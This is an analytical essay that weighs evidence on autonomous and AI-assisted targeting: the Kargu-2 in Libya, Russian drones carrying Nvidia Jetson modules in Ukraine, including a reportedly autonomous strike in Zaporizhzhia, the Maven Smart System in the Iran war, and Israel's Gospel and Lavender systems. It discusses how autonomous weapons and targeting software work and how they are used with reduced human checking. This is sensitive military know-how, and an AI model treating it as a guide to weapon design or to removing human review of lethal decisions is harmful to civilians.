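According to UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, the drones would meet most definitions of an autonomous weapon if they could carry out every step of a strike and tell many kinds of target apart. If they only locked on to targets and tracked them by camera, they would be closer to a heat-seeking missile. The essay guesses that they could pick out moving objects, and perhaps tell people from cars, but could not prioritize targets. This is plausible, but the Panel published too little technical detail to confirm it.

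### The Turkish denials

In a Nikkei Asia interview relayed by The EurAsian Times, STM's chief executive, Güleryüz, said that an attack needed "a manual operator pressing a button" and that the operator could cancel it at any time beforehand. İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said that the Turkish armed forces had an unambiguous procedure for issuing the final order. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* adds the complaint that the Panel relied on people whose names it kept confidential. This is only partly true, because the footnote also lists published analyses.

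Both men had an export product to protect. Demir's answer also covers only Turkish crews, and the Panel did not say whether Turks or Libyans operated the drones.

Güleryüz's denial is more useful because it conflicts with the Panel's account on a point that a specialist could test. An operator needs a working link to be able to cancel an attack until the last moment, but the Panel wrote that the drones did not need one. A specialist with an intact Kargu-2 running the 2020 software could cut the link and see whether the drone still attacked. This would show what the drone could do, but not how crews in Libya used it.

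STM's management uses the word "autonomous" more freely when selling a product. In a 2025 STM press release, Güleryüz called the Kargu with a radio-frequency seeker "a fully autonomous, smart electronic warfare solution".

### How the Libyan claim hardened

The news reports began about 11 weeks after the date of the Panel's report. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opens with the unqualified statement that a drone able to select its own targets "attacked soldiers during a civil conflict in Libya". The qualifier "if confirmed" appears only in the next sentence.

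Two American radio stations published the same NPR story under different headlines on 1 June 2021. WRVO's headline (2021) was that the drone "was used in combat", according to the UN, while Connecticut Public's (2021) was that the UN report only "suggests" a first battlefield killing. In both versions, NPR acknowledges that the Panel did not explicitly say the weapon killed anyone.

The same story describes "a March 2020 skirmish", but the Panel was describing a campaign. The government announced its offensive on 27 March, retook the western coast in April and pushed Haftar's forces away from Tripoli by early June, so most of the retreat must have come after March. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* is more cautious, stating that the attacks "may have taken place" that month. Naming a precise month makes a general remark about a campaign look like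 a report of a particular incident.

A Business Insider headline, visible in a post that The EurAsian Times reproduced, described a "rogue killer drone" that hunted down a person "without being instructed to". The Panel had written nearly the opposite, that people programmed the weapons to attack. By 2022, the Indian outlet Editorji was reporting that the drone had attacked a single soldier without any command while in a "highly efficient autonomous mode", a phrase it credited to a military news site. The nearest wording in the Panel's paragraphs is "highly effective combination", which refers to armed drones and autonomous weapons working together against air defences.

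Specialists also hedged one claim about the Libyan case while stating a related one as fact. Rešlová introduces the case by writing that an autonomous weapon "might have been deployed in Libya, where it targeted fleeing fighters". She qualifies the deployment with "might" but states the targeting without qualification. The UNIDIR essay concludes that it is "impossible to say" whether the attack crossed the threshold of autonomous warfare, but later treats the "real-world use" of the system as a fact from which to draw lessons.

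These accounts all trace back to the same two paragraphs, and none of them added a witness, a piece of wreckage or a log.

### The Kub in Ukraine in 2022

In March 2022, photographs of a crashed Kub drone in Kyiv set off a similar debate. The manufacturer, ZALA, had advertised software that recognises objects by type, and commentators asked whether Russia had sent an autonomous weapon to Ukraine. The photographs were enough to identify the drone, which is more than the Panel published about any single attack in Libya. But they could not show whether it contained the advertised software or whether its crew had used that software.

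Gregory Allen, an AI policy specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, concluded in May 2022 that Russia had probably not used AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine, though he warned that this could change. Later evidence about the Kub supports his conclusion. Oryx's analysts noted that it lacks camera guidance. If so, recognition software would have had no images to analyze, and the simplest explanation is that the Kub flew to preset coordinates. In the few published strikes, it missed more often than it hit, which would also be consistent with targets moving after the coordinates were set.

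Allen's judgement describes an earlier stage of the war. By 2026, both sides were using machine vision on a large scale to steer drones into targets that operators had chosen, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of reporting by The New York Times. Both were also testing drones that choose their own targets. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces had tested such drones in Russian-occupied Crimea.

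A Ukrainian manufacturer has claimed that autonomous drones killed two Russian soldiers in a test near Bakhmut about two years before the Zaporizhzhia attack. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which relays the claim from New Scientist, reports that ten quadcopters were sent towards the front line with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. This account is more specific than anything in the Panel's report, as it gives a number of drones, a place and an outcome. The manufacturer should know how its drones worked, but it may also gain from a reputation for having been first. A log or video from one of the ten drones would help confirm the account.

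### Identifying recovered parts

The Libyan case lacked evidence from wreckage. When wreckage is available, investigators photograph the fragments, read any markings and serial numbers, and compare the shapes and dimensions with known examples. The Open Source Munitions Portal, run by the research groups Airwars and Armament Research Services, helps with these comparisons by publishing photographs of munitions from recent conflicts. At least two experts review each identification, which should catch careless mistakes, but they can both be wrong if they use the same faulty reference picture. The portal covers only the munition itself, so even a perfect identification does not explain how the crew used it.

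Wreckage sometimes shows something about the human role in an attack. In January 2020 a missile killed about 30 cadets at a military academy in Tripoli. A Libyan technical committee, whose findings the UN Panel reproduced, identified the fragments as parts of a Blue Arrow 7, a Chinese laser-guided missile. Such missiles home in on laser light reflected from the target, so a person, or equipment that a person had aimed, must have been pointing a laser at it.

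A general-purpose computer reveals much less, because what it does depends on its software. Nvidia's Jetson Orin, for example, is a small computer for robots and machine vision that costs a few hundred dollars. A drone could use one to recognise targets, but also to navigate by comparing the ground with stored images, keep a marked target in view or process video for an operator.

Ukrainian specialists have found Nvidia computers in many kinds of Russian weapons. For *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, Jackson (2026) searched the Ukrainian military intelligence agency's public database of foreign parts. In mid-November 2026, it held 6,377 component records, nine of them for Nvidia products. The Russian systems with Nvidia parts included the Lancet, which an operator can steer by camera, and ZALA reconnaissance drones, which observe targets rather than crash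 into them. An Nvidia part is therefore weak evidence that a weapon selects its own targets. The number of records also does not show how many drones carry Nvidia parts.

In June 2025 the radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov, known as Flash, published photographs of a wrecked Russian version of the Iranian Shahed drone. Litnarovych's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI‑Powered Shahed‑136 Drone* reports that it carried a Jetson Orin computer, a camera and a direct radio control system. An operator may therefore have been able to see the target through the camera and steer the drone by radio.

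Five days later, Ukrainian military intelligence gave UNITED24 Media its analysis of a drone numbered MS001, probably the same model. The drone had the usual flight controller, power supply and navigation system, but better video streaming and a new signal processor built around a Jetson. The agency wrote only of "potential AI capabilities". A Ukrainian general described the drone as a predator that finds targets by itself, but his parts list, as reported by Tom's Hardware, included a radio modem. The modem does not disprove his claim, since a drone that picks its own targets may still send back data, but the parts would be the same if a person picked the targets.

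A part can also help to date a weapon. On 12 August 2026, Ukrainian intelligence announced that it had found a Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. The chip's markings showed that it was made in March 2025, so the missile could not have been finished before then. Shilov (2026) appropriately presented the find as a claim in the headline, *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims*, and wrote that the chip "may indicate" the use of AI.

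### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Seven weeks later, The New York Times reported that an experimental AI system had guided the drone without an operator.

The newspaper's Ukrainian sources believed that people had programmed the drone to fly to this gas station and left the final choice of target to the software. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), engineers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before it reached its target.

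Meduza gives the most detailed account of the evidence. The recovered Molniya drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found Jetson Orin computers in the wreckage. At least one was unencrypted, so they could read its memory, which held pictures of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object the drone was supposed to recognise and attack. Meduza lists no video of the fatal flight.

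The hardware is well documented. Reporters saw the wreckage of two drones and photographed the module in each, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins. Ukrainian specialists had found the same combination of drone and module before the attack. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* describes a drone that Beskrestnov examined, which had a camera and a computer but no visible control antenna.

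The evidence that the drone had no link to an operator is also fairly convincing. Radio silence alone would not rule out a pilot, because a drone can receive commands without transmitting, but it needs an antenna to do so, and specialists noticed that the antennas were missing. A pilot could have used a fibre-optic cable instead, but none of the accounts mentions one, and the same specialists would hardly have overlooked a spool of cable. A piloted attack is therefore very unlikely. An operator is also unlikely to have marked the target during the flight, because the operator would have needed to see the camera's picture.

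Preset coordinates are much harder to rule out. A drone that flies to a fixed point by comparing the ground below with stored images also needs a camera, a computer and pictures of the terrain, and it can work without an antenna. Wreckage with these features could therefore come from a drone that did not choose its own target. The crew could even have loaded a picture of a particular tank before launch, so that the software only had to find the target a person had chosen.

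The case for autonomous targeting therefore depends mainly on the code, but the accounts disagree about which drone it came from. According to Meduza, Ukrainian officials said they had read the module from the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, but Russia had sent many drones at the city, and the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians does not appear in the newspaper's article. The Insider writes that the computers came from other Russian drones. In *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*, Yildirim (2026) writes that officials recovered one from the debris of the fatal drone, and treats this find as what revealed the drone's autonomy.

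Suppose, as an invented example, that an analyst initially thinks a drone is equally likely to have flown to preset coordinates or to have had its target chosen by software. Suppose also that examiners would find a list of target categories in 90% of drones whose software chooses targets, and in 20% of those that only fly to coordinates. Finding the list then has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 and raises the probability that software chose the target from 50% to 82%. But if there is only a 70% chance that the fatal drone ran the same software as the examined one, and the estimate otherwise stays at 50%, the overall probability is 0.7 × 82% + 0.3 × 50%, or about 72%.

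The crash also makes it uncertain whether the drone was aiming at a propane tank, because it hit a building first. It may have selected a tank and then failed to steer around the building, or it may have hit the building before selecting anything. A drone flying to preset coordinates could have crashed in the same place.

The conclusion that this was an autonomous attack is therefore an expert judgement, but it has much better support than the Libyan claim. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Her opinion is not independent evidence if she relied on the same wreckage.

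The Ukrainian officials involved have a stake in the story because they want foreign governments to stop parts such as NVIDIA chips from reaching Russia. In dev.ua's *Autonomous Russian AI drone with NVIDIA chip killed three civilians in Zaporizhia*, the city's air defence commander compares the future to the film Terminator. But Ukraine is testing similar systems, which gives it some reason not to overstate the significance of Russian ones. Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident.

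This claim came to be stated as fact more quickly than the Libyan one. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), published the same day as the investigation, does not mention experts or reports in its headline. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026) calls the attack one of the first "confirmed" cases of its kind and states that the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station". According to the Ukrainian account, people selected the gas station and the drone did not hit its target.

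That error hides the decision that put civilians at risk. If the account is right, Russian operators chose to attack a gas station in an inhabited city, and the software only selected which part of it to hit. A drone flying to preset coordinates would have put the three victims in much the same danger.

### What recovered software could show

A processor shows that a drone could run recognition software. A list of target categories shows that someone installed such software. A mission file might show that the crew switched it on, and might give the search area and the confidence required for a match. To establish that the software chose the target in a particular attack, an investigator would need a log with the time of each detection, the category and confidence that the software assigned, and the change of course that followed. Stored camera frames would show what the software had detected.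 The published accounts of the Zaporizhzhia modules mention terrain images and code but no such log.

According to UNIDIR's essay, even opening up a weapon may not reveal what it can do. This is especially true of machine learning. Examiners can read the names of a trained network's categories, but the rest of the network is a very large set of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them whether it would mistake a water tank for a propane tank. With an intact module, examiners could run the software on film of the approach to the gas station, which would show what it tends to select but not what it selected on 6 July.

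The surviving wrecks are a biased sample. Ukrainian officials said that some of the drones exploded while others failed to detonate and stayed largely intact. The readable modules therefore come disproportionately from drones that failed, some of which may never have got as far as choosing a target. The logs most likely to be destroyed are those from drones that exploded and killed someone.

Outsiders also depend on whoever holds the module. Nvidia could confirm the hardware from a photograph, but the public knows the code only through the Ukrainian side's description. Ukraine could give outside specialists a complete copy of the memory, with its hash, so they could check the list of targets and look for a log. It has reason to hesitate, because publication would show Russian engineers which files to encrypt next time. If Ukrainian forces have learned to disguise fuel tanks from the software,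 publication could also help the Russians fix that weakness.

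## Official statements and insider accounts of targeting software

Targeting software leaves outsiders even less to examine than a wrecked drone does, because it runs on servers and ordinary computers, with no distinctive object to photograph or recover. A bombed house looks the same whether an analyst identified it after a month's work or a program proposed it that morning. Human Rights Watch (2024) illustrated its questions and answers about Israel's digital tools with a photograph of a military technologist at his workstation. The photograph dates from June 2023, four months before the war in Gaza began, so it cannot show how anyone chose targets in that war.

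The human role is also spread over more people. One person may set the software's criteria, another review its suggestions, a third estimate the harm to civilians and a fourth approve the strike, and each may assume that someone else has checked the intelligence. In *Gaza*, Human Rights Watch wrote that it had not been possible to document when and where the Israeli military used its tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. Outsiders depend on what the software's owners announce, what users tell reporters and what appears in contracts and other documents.

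### The Maven Smart System on screen

American military commands use the Maven Smart System (MSS) to combine intelligence, choose targets and assign weapons to them. It grew out of Project Maven, the drone-video programme that began in 2017, and its main contractor is the data company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that "Maven" refers to the whole programme, including the models that recognise objects in images, while MSS is the platform where people see the results. A report that "Maven" was used in a strike could therefore mean that a model detected the target, or only that staff used the platform's map.

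On 12 March 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the platform at a Palantir conference. Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, a third-party transcript with a summary of the screens, lists roughly these steps:

1. A recognition model draws boxes around vehicles in live video.
2. A user picks one detection and sends it to a target board.
3. The target moves across the board through columns labelled "deliberate", "dynamic", "in execution" and "complete".
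4. The software ranks the available weapons by criteria that users can adjust, such as time to target, fuel and munitions.
5. The user selects one. In the demonstration the top match, "STRYKER1", needed 4 minutes and 23 seconds to reach the target.
6. After the strike, the screen records the damage.

CSIS adds that in the Pentagon's public demonstrations the user also orders the strike from the same screen. The process shown keeps a person in the loop at every important step, but the demonstrations do not show who has the authority to approve a strike, whether a lawyer sees the file, or what evidence the approver has to open first. The 4 minutes and 23 seconds are the weapon's travel time and do not indicate how long anyone spends deciding.

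Al-Monitor (2026) describes what is probably the same demonstration, in which an official explained how Maven "magically" turns an observed threat into a targeting workflow. In Flecto's transcript, Stanley used "magically" for a smaller step, in which a *detection* appears on the target board after three clicks. A box around a vehicle means only that the software has recognised a vehicle, and someone still has to decide whether it is a threat.

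Stanley did not say whether the data on the screen came from a real operation. He was probably using a prepared scenario, since the result was so tidy, with the target more than 95% destroyed and no collateral damage. Sample data can still show which functions the platform has and in what order people use them, but not how carefully they use them in a war.

Other screens are weaker evidence. In a 2023 Palantir video, an analyst asks an AI assistant for possible courses of action, but CSIS notes that the company was still planning the capabilities shown. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, made with the AI Now Institute, takes readers through a realistic but openly fictional targeting screen on which an analyst has three minutes to review a suspect. A screenshot of it could easily circulate without being labelled as fiction.

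### Faster decisions and less staff time

Stanley said that the process in his demonstration used to take hours. The time saved could have come from collecting data or from analysing it. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Taken literally, that means three minutes of analysis in a 100-minute task. If Maven cut the task to ten minutes, analysts could spend more than three minutes on analysis, or they could spend one minute on it and move on to the next target.

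The total time does not show which of these possibilities is correct. CSIS nevertheless concludes that MSS can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor", but offers no direct evidence for this. It also relies partly on unpublished Palantir documents, which readers cannot check.

According to an assessment of American exercises in 2023 and 2024, quoted by CSIS, about 20 people using MSS matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If both groups handled the same number of targets in the same time, the staff time per target fell by about 99%. The larger number may include support staff, and an exercise can leave out much of the uncertainty of a real war. Even so, the platform appears to have replaced a great deal of human work, some of which may have been checking.

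### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that Central Command, which ran the campaign, acknowledged using a range of AI tools to manage data. Its forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By the following week, the number of targets had passed 5,500. Central Command's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in a video that week that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop. The Morung Express's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* quotes him telling a Pentagon briefing in April that humans are "always in the loop".

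These statements are good evidence that AI tools helped with targeting in the war, because the commander had no need to disclose their use. They are much weaker evidence about the quality of human control, because an officer makes the final decision whether they approve a list of 50 targets after a glance or a single target after studying it for a day.

CSIS describes the 1,000 targets as a tenfold increase over what was possible before MSS. But Cooper called the campaign nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, before Maven existed. The two comparisons may use different measures, and CSIS does not explain its baseline. The first day is also a poor test of how fast people can approve targets. An attacker who chooses the date of a war can prepare the target list for months, so some targets may have been approved well before the war began.

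Writers can also cite a general description of the platform as an account of its use in the war. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites Stanley's conference talk for an account of how Maven worked "as employed in Iran". Flecto's transcript of that talk does not mention Iran. The transcript may be incomplete, but Stanley seems to have been describing the platform in general. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that all US combatant commands now use Maven for intelligence and operations. This makes its use against Iran very likely, but does not show which functions the staff used or for which strikes.

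The most disputed strike hit a school on the first day. According to The Truth International's *US confirms AI tools used in Iran war*, a preliminary investigation found American forces responsible. Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* notes that no official will say whether Maven was involved and argues that this practically proves it was, since officials would otherwise deny it. This assumes that officials would readily discuss harmless details of a strike under investigation. If, for example, they would stay silent in 95% of cases in which Maven was involved and 85% of cases in which it was not, their silence would be only weak evidence of its involvement, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.1.

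Outsiders learned more about the language models in MSS from a contract dispute. CSIS reports that the models had come from the AI company Anthropic, and that press reports described the Pentagon using Anthropic's model Claude through MSS during the war. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that restricted the model's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk. The dispute shows that the Pentagon wanted those limits removed, but not that it had used Claude for either purpose.

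### Gospel and Lavender in the Israeli military's words

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) have used at least two programs to help find targets in Gaza. According to reporting summarised by IEMed (2025), Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) helps to create profiles of fixed targets such as buildings, and Lavender does the same for people.

Before the programs became controversial, Israeli commanders boasted about them. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that the military used to create 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war "the machine produced 100 targets in one day". That is about 730 times the earlier rate, but he was counting targets added to a list and did not say how long people spent checking them.

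On 2 November 2023, less than a month into the war, the IDF published a short account of Gospel. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that the account described the military's targets directorate using Gospel to produce targets rapidly. Defense Mirror's *The Truth About Israel's "Gospel"* quotes another passage, which gives the goal as a "complete match" between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. A match is good evidence of accuracy if the person identifies the target without seeing the recommendation, but if they see it first, a complete match could equally mean that people always accept what the system recommends.

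The Washington Post investigated both programs in a late 2024 article, which the NZ Herald reprinted. According to the article, the same release used dramatic music and exploding buildings to announce that Gospel had helped the military bomb 12,000 targets. That number is close to the total for the war at that point. The IDF reported 15,000 targets by 10 November, or roughly 430 a day, which implies a total of 11,000 to 12,000 on 2 November. The 12,000 therefore probably included targets that analysts had found without Gospel.

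Official statements changed in tone after the first critical reports. In a June 2024 statement, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls it "completely false" that the programs select targets autonomously. According to the IDF, Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to research, and Lavender is a database that organises intelligence about members of armed groups. The IDF says an analyst must examine each suggestion independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike.

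The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, since a tool can help to "produce" targets that people then check. But the emphasis moved from speed to human responsibility after speed had become an embarrassment, much as STM's language about the Kargu changed. The 2024 statement mainly sets out rules for what analysts are supposed to do. It gives no figures for how long their checks took or how many suggestions they rejected.

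In its reply to the Guardian about Lavender, the IDF wrote that it uses no AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives" or tries to predict whether someone is one. This is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, in which "Col. Yoav", the head of an Israeli military AI centre, described a program that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said it had helped to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads. He was promoting his unit's work before the war, so he had no reason to invent a function that would later embarrass it. The IDF may mean that only an analyst's final decision counts as identification, or the lecture may have been about a different program, since the published extracts do not mention Lavender.

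### What the intelligence officers described

+972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023 with the Hebrew-language site Local Call, drew on seven people who worked in Israeli intelligence or had done so. Some of them had taken part in operations in Gaza for military intelligence or the air force. The title quotes a former officer, who said a person looks at the targets before each attack but "need not spend a lot of time on them". Some of the other sources described earlier wars.

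The second investigation, +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), drew on sources closer to the events, six intelligence officers who had all served in the current war and worked directly with AI for choosing people to kill. They said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and marked as many as 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, they said, the army let officers act on Lavender's lists without checking the reasons for each choice. A separate program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home.

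The Post interviewed more than a dozen people and obtained documents. Its sources supported parts of this account but not all of it.

| Subject | +972 Magazine's sources | Washington Post's sources | IDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for individuals | Lavender rates people from 1 to 100 | Three people also describe a likelihood score | Lavender is a database |
| Time spent on a target | One officer took about 20 seconds | Three minutes to five hours | No figure |
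| Checks on Lavender's suggestions | Only that the target was a man | Two human sources before the war, later one, sometimes none; at times only that the target was male | An analyst always examines the suggestion independently |

The well-known figure of 20 seconds comes from one senior officer, B., who said he spent about that long on each person and checked only that the target was a man, for instance by listening to a voice. A strike still required an estimate of civilian deaths, though the sources called this estimate crude and the permitted number of deaths very high. It is therefore wrong to write that Israel approved its strikes in 20 seconds.

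The Post's range of three minutes to five hours covers suggestions from both Gospel and Lavender, but excludes B.'s figure of 20 seconds. He may have belonged to an unusually hasty unit, or the Post's sources may not have known about the quickest checks. More importantly, both investigations report that people sometimes checked only the target's sex.

The Post also wrote, citing former officials, that reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a piece of intelligence came from an algorithm or a human source. If so, a commander could follow the official procedure carefully and still not know that a program had proposed the target.

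### The 90% accuracy claim

The sources said the army approved the wide use of Lavender after officers had checked several hundred of its choices by hand and found 90% of them correct. A random sample of that size is large enough to be useful, since with 300 people the 95% margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points either way.

The error rate depends on the definition of "correct" and on the score threshold. The officers checked whether people were affiliated with Hamas, and one source complained that the team training Lavender had counted some civil defence workers as operatives. B. said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower scores, and that at some settings Lavender marked police officers and civil defence staff. A sample taken at one threshold does not give the error rate at a lower one.

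The figure of 37,000, which B. called the peak, allows a rough check of the 10% error rate. If 90% of the people marked had been militants, that would be 33,300 people. Israel estimated at the time that Hamas had about 30,000 members. Both figures could be right only if Lavender had identified practically all of them, plus at least 3,300 members of Islamic Jihad, the other group it covered. That seems unlikely, so the error rate at the peak was probably higher than 10%. However, the estimate of Hamas's strength is uncertain, and the IDF denies that the list was of people to kill.

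The army did not attack all 37,000 people on Lavender's list, and many of the people who died in these strikes were relatives and neighbours whom Lavender had never marked. Multiplying 37,000 by the 10% error rate therefore does not give a sound estimate of how many civilians were killed by mistake.

### Testing anonymous testimony

The sources had good reason to hide their names, since according to the Post, describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel. But readers cannot check an anonymous source's job, dates of service or grudges, or learn whether the same person spoke to two publications. The Post's dozen sources and the magazine's six might overlap, in which case their agreement would count for less.

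Some details in the two investigations may also come from the same written source. Both mention that belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise a person's score. The same example appears in a 2021 book on military AI by Yossi Sariel, who then commanded Israel's signals intelligence unit, 8200. Someone who had read the book could repeat the example without having used Lavender. But the book also shows that a senior commander wanted such a program and regarded human analysts as a "bottleneck", which makes the testimony more plausible.

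Statements that reflect badly on the speaker deserve extra weight. B. said that he had "zero added value as a human", and another source said he had once added about 1,200 people to a tracking program on his own initiative. Anonymity makes such confessions less risky, but people rarely make up stories in which they behave badly. The sources also held different opinions. One defended relying on Lavender for junior militants, arguing that checking each of them was not worth an officer's time, and B. trusted its statistics more than he trusted a soldier who had just lost a friend.

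Contradictions between sources also help test the insider accounts. One source said that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two of the war. But the army reportedly approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks in, and another source said that tens of thousands of people were added to the tracking programs a few weeks after that. The sources also disagreed on whether they were allowed to kill 15 or 20 civilians along with a junior militant. The limits kept changing, so officers in different units could honestly remember different rules. The conflicting dates matter more because they leave it unclear how many strikes relied on Lavender.

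In *Expedient or Reckless?*, war crimes researcher Elliott (2024) tried to test the testimony against the military's own figures. The air force said it struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of bombing, or 36 an hour. Elliott guessed that about ten military lawyers were reviewing targets at any time and concluded that careful review at that pace was implausible. On his figures, each lawyer had nearly 17 minutes per target, which is short for a decision to bomb a building but 50 times as long as B.'s check. Those 100 hours ended well before the army reportedly approved Lavender's lists, and analysts had probably prepared some of the targets before the war.

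In a comment below the article, Cox, a former US military lawyer, objected that armies do not need a lawyer to review every target and that Elliott had trusted unnamed sources too readily. Elliott replied that many targets in the first wave were probably not urgent, so the military had time to be more careful. *Beyond The Headlines* (2024), a legal commentary, agrees with Cox that the criticism of Gospel rests partly on misunderstandings of how armed forces work. These experts know military procedure well, but none could say what the analysts did in October 2023.

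Elliott's explanation is that the military describes how people should use the programs, while the sources describe how people did use them. This fits most of the evidence, including the Post's finding that the army relaxed its rules when the war began. It does not explain the military's denial that any program predicts who is a militant, because that denial is about what the software does, not how people use it.

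Staffing figures suggest the short checks were a choice. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the "target factory". If a third of them were on duty at any time, they had 2,400 working hours a day, or 33,600 in two weeks, which is enough for 54 minutes on each of 37,000 people. The soldiers also had thousands of buildings to assess, so the time available per person would have been much shorter, but it could still have been well above 20 seconds. This agrees with the source who said the army did not want to spend the time on junior militants.

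People who talk to reporters also differ from those who stay silent. The London Review of Books mentions that 43 veterans of Unit 8200 signed a public letter in 2014 after an earlier war in Gaza. Troubled officers are probably more likely to come forward, and they may have seen the worst practices or remember them best. Officers who talk with permission have the opposite bias. Testimony is therefore much better evidence that something happened, if several people saw it independently, than of how often it happened.

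Commentary by analysts adds expertise but no new witnesses. RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI* and its successor, *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, both rely on press reports and military statements to describe what the programs did. Counting them as two more confirmations would mean counting +972 Magazine's sources again.

### New evidence since 2025

*Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), a later Associated Press (AP) report based on internal company records, gives more detail about the data that feed the targeting programs. In March 2024 the Israeli military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI was nearly 200 times its level before the week leading up to the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The data it stored on Microsoft's servers had doubled to 13.6 petabytes by July 2024.

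Billing and usage records have an advantage over testimony because the company keeps them for its own purposes, before any journalist asks. But a 200-fold rise can start from almost nothing. The records show heavy use of transcription and translation, but not what the military did with the results. An intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues that he had seen targeting mistakes based on faulty machine translation from Arabic into Hebrew. The military said that an Arabic speaker is supposed to check translations.

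The AP also asked about one strike that two sources considered a mistake. In the answer, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a military spokesperson denied that AI had played a part in the airstrike itself but would not say whether AI had helped select the target. This partial answer is more informative than silence, but it is not an admission that AI helped select the target, since the spokesperson may not have known.

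In April 2025 The New York Times cited nine anonymous American and Israeli defence officials on Israel's wartime AI projects. Al-Quds (2025) summarises the report, which connects an AI audio tool to an attack in which, according to Airwars, more than 125 civilians died. Because the report names the attack, investigators can compare the officials' account with the place, the date and the victims.

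The military has not changed its position. In a list of questions and answers in the October 2026 version of its statement, it repeats that neither program independently decides on a target. It has published no logs, rejection rates or sample files.

### Contracts and inventories

Procurement records show what a government buys and are seldom written to impress the public, but they are easy to misread. CSIS reports that the ceiling of Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025, but the Pentagon added the MSS work to that contract only in the autumn. A ceiling is also the most the government may spend, so actual spending may be lower. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for MSS and a second platform combined, and CSIS gives no separate figure for MSS.

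CSIS estimates that MSS has about 80,000 users, but this is a projection. MSS reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS doubled that number twice because Palantir claims that it doubles every six months. Many of these users may use the platform only for supplies or maintenance, not for targeting.

In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered that MSS become a "program of record", with its own place in the budget. Outsiders should then be able to track its yearly costs. Budget documents could show that the Pentagon had paid for a new recognition model or a faster approval screen, but not whether an officer had looked at the evidence before using it.

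American agencies must also publish inventories of how they use AI. The 2024 inventory lists more than 2,000 uses, but the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, as are national security uses elsewhere. Audits have found that even the agencies covered left out some uses or classified them inconsistently. The absence of targeting software from the inventory is therefore not evidence that the military doesn't use it.

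### Looking for AI in official prose

In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) tried to get around such gaps by looking for AI-written text in documents that governments publish anyway. They compare their method to that of the economist Armen Alchian, who in 1954 used share prices to infer that lithium was the fuel in the new hydrogen bomb.

The study covered 3,068 documents from ten sources, four American and six Chinese, including the US Army journal *Military Review*, news from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and the Chinese army's newspaper. It included up to 100 documents per source from each of the years 2021, 2024, 2025 and 2026, ending on 25 April 2026. Pangram, a commercial detector, split each document into passages and calculated what fraction looked AI-generated. The documents from 2021, before chatbots became common, served as a check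 on false positives.

The detector flagged almost nothing from 2021. By 2026, four of the ten sources had statistically significant signs of AI writing. The average flagged fraction was 7% for the Chinese sources (95% confidence interval 2% to 12%) and 5% for the American ones (1% to 11%). These intervals overlap too much to tell which government uses AI more.
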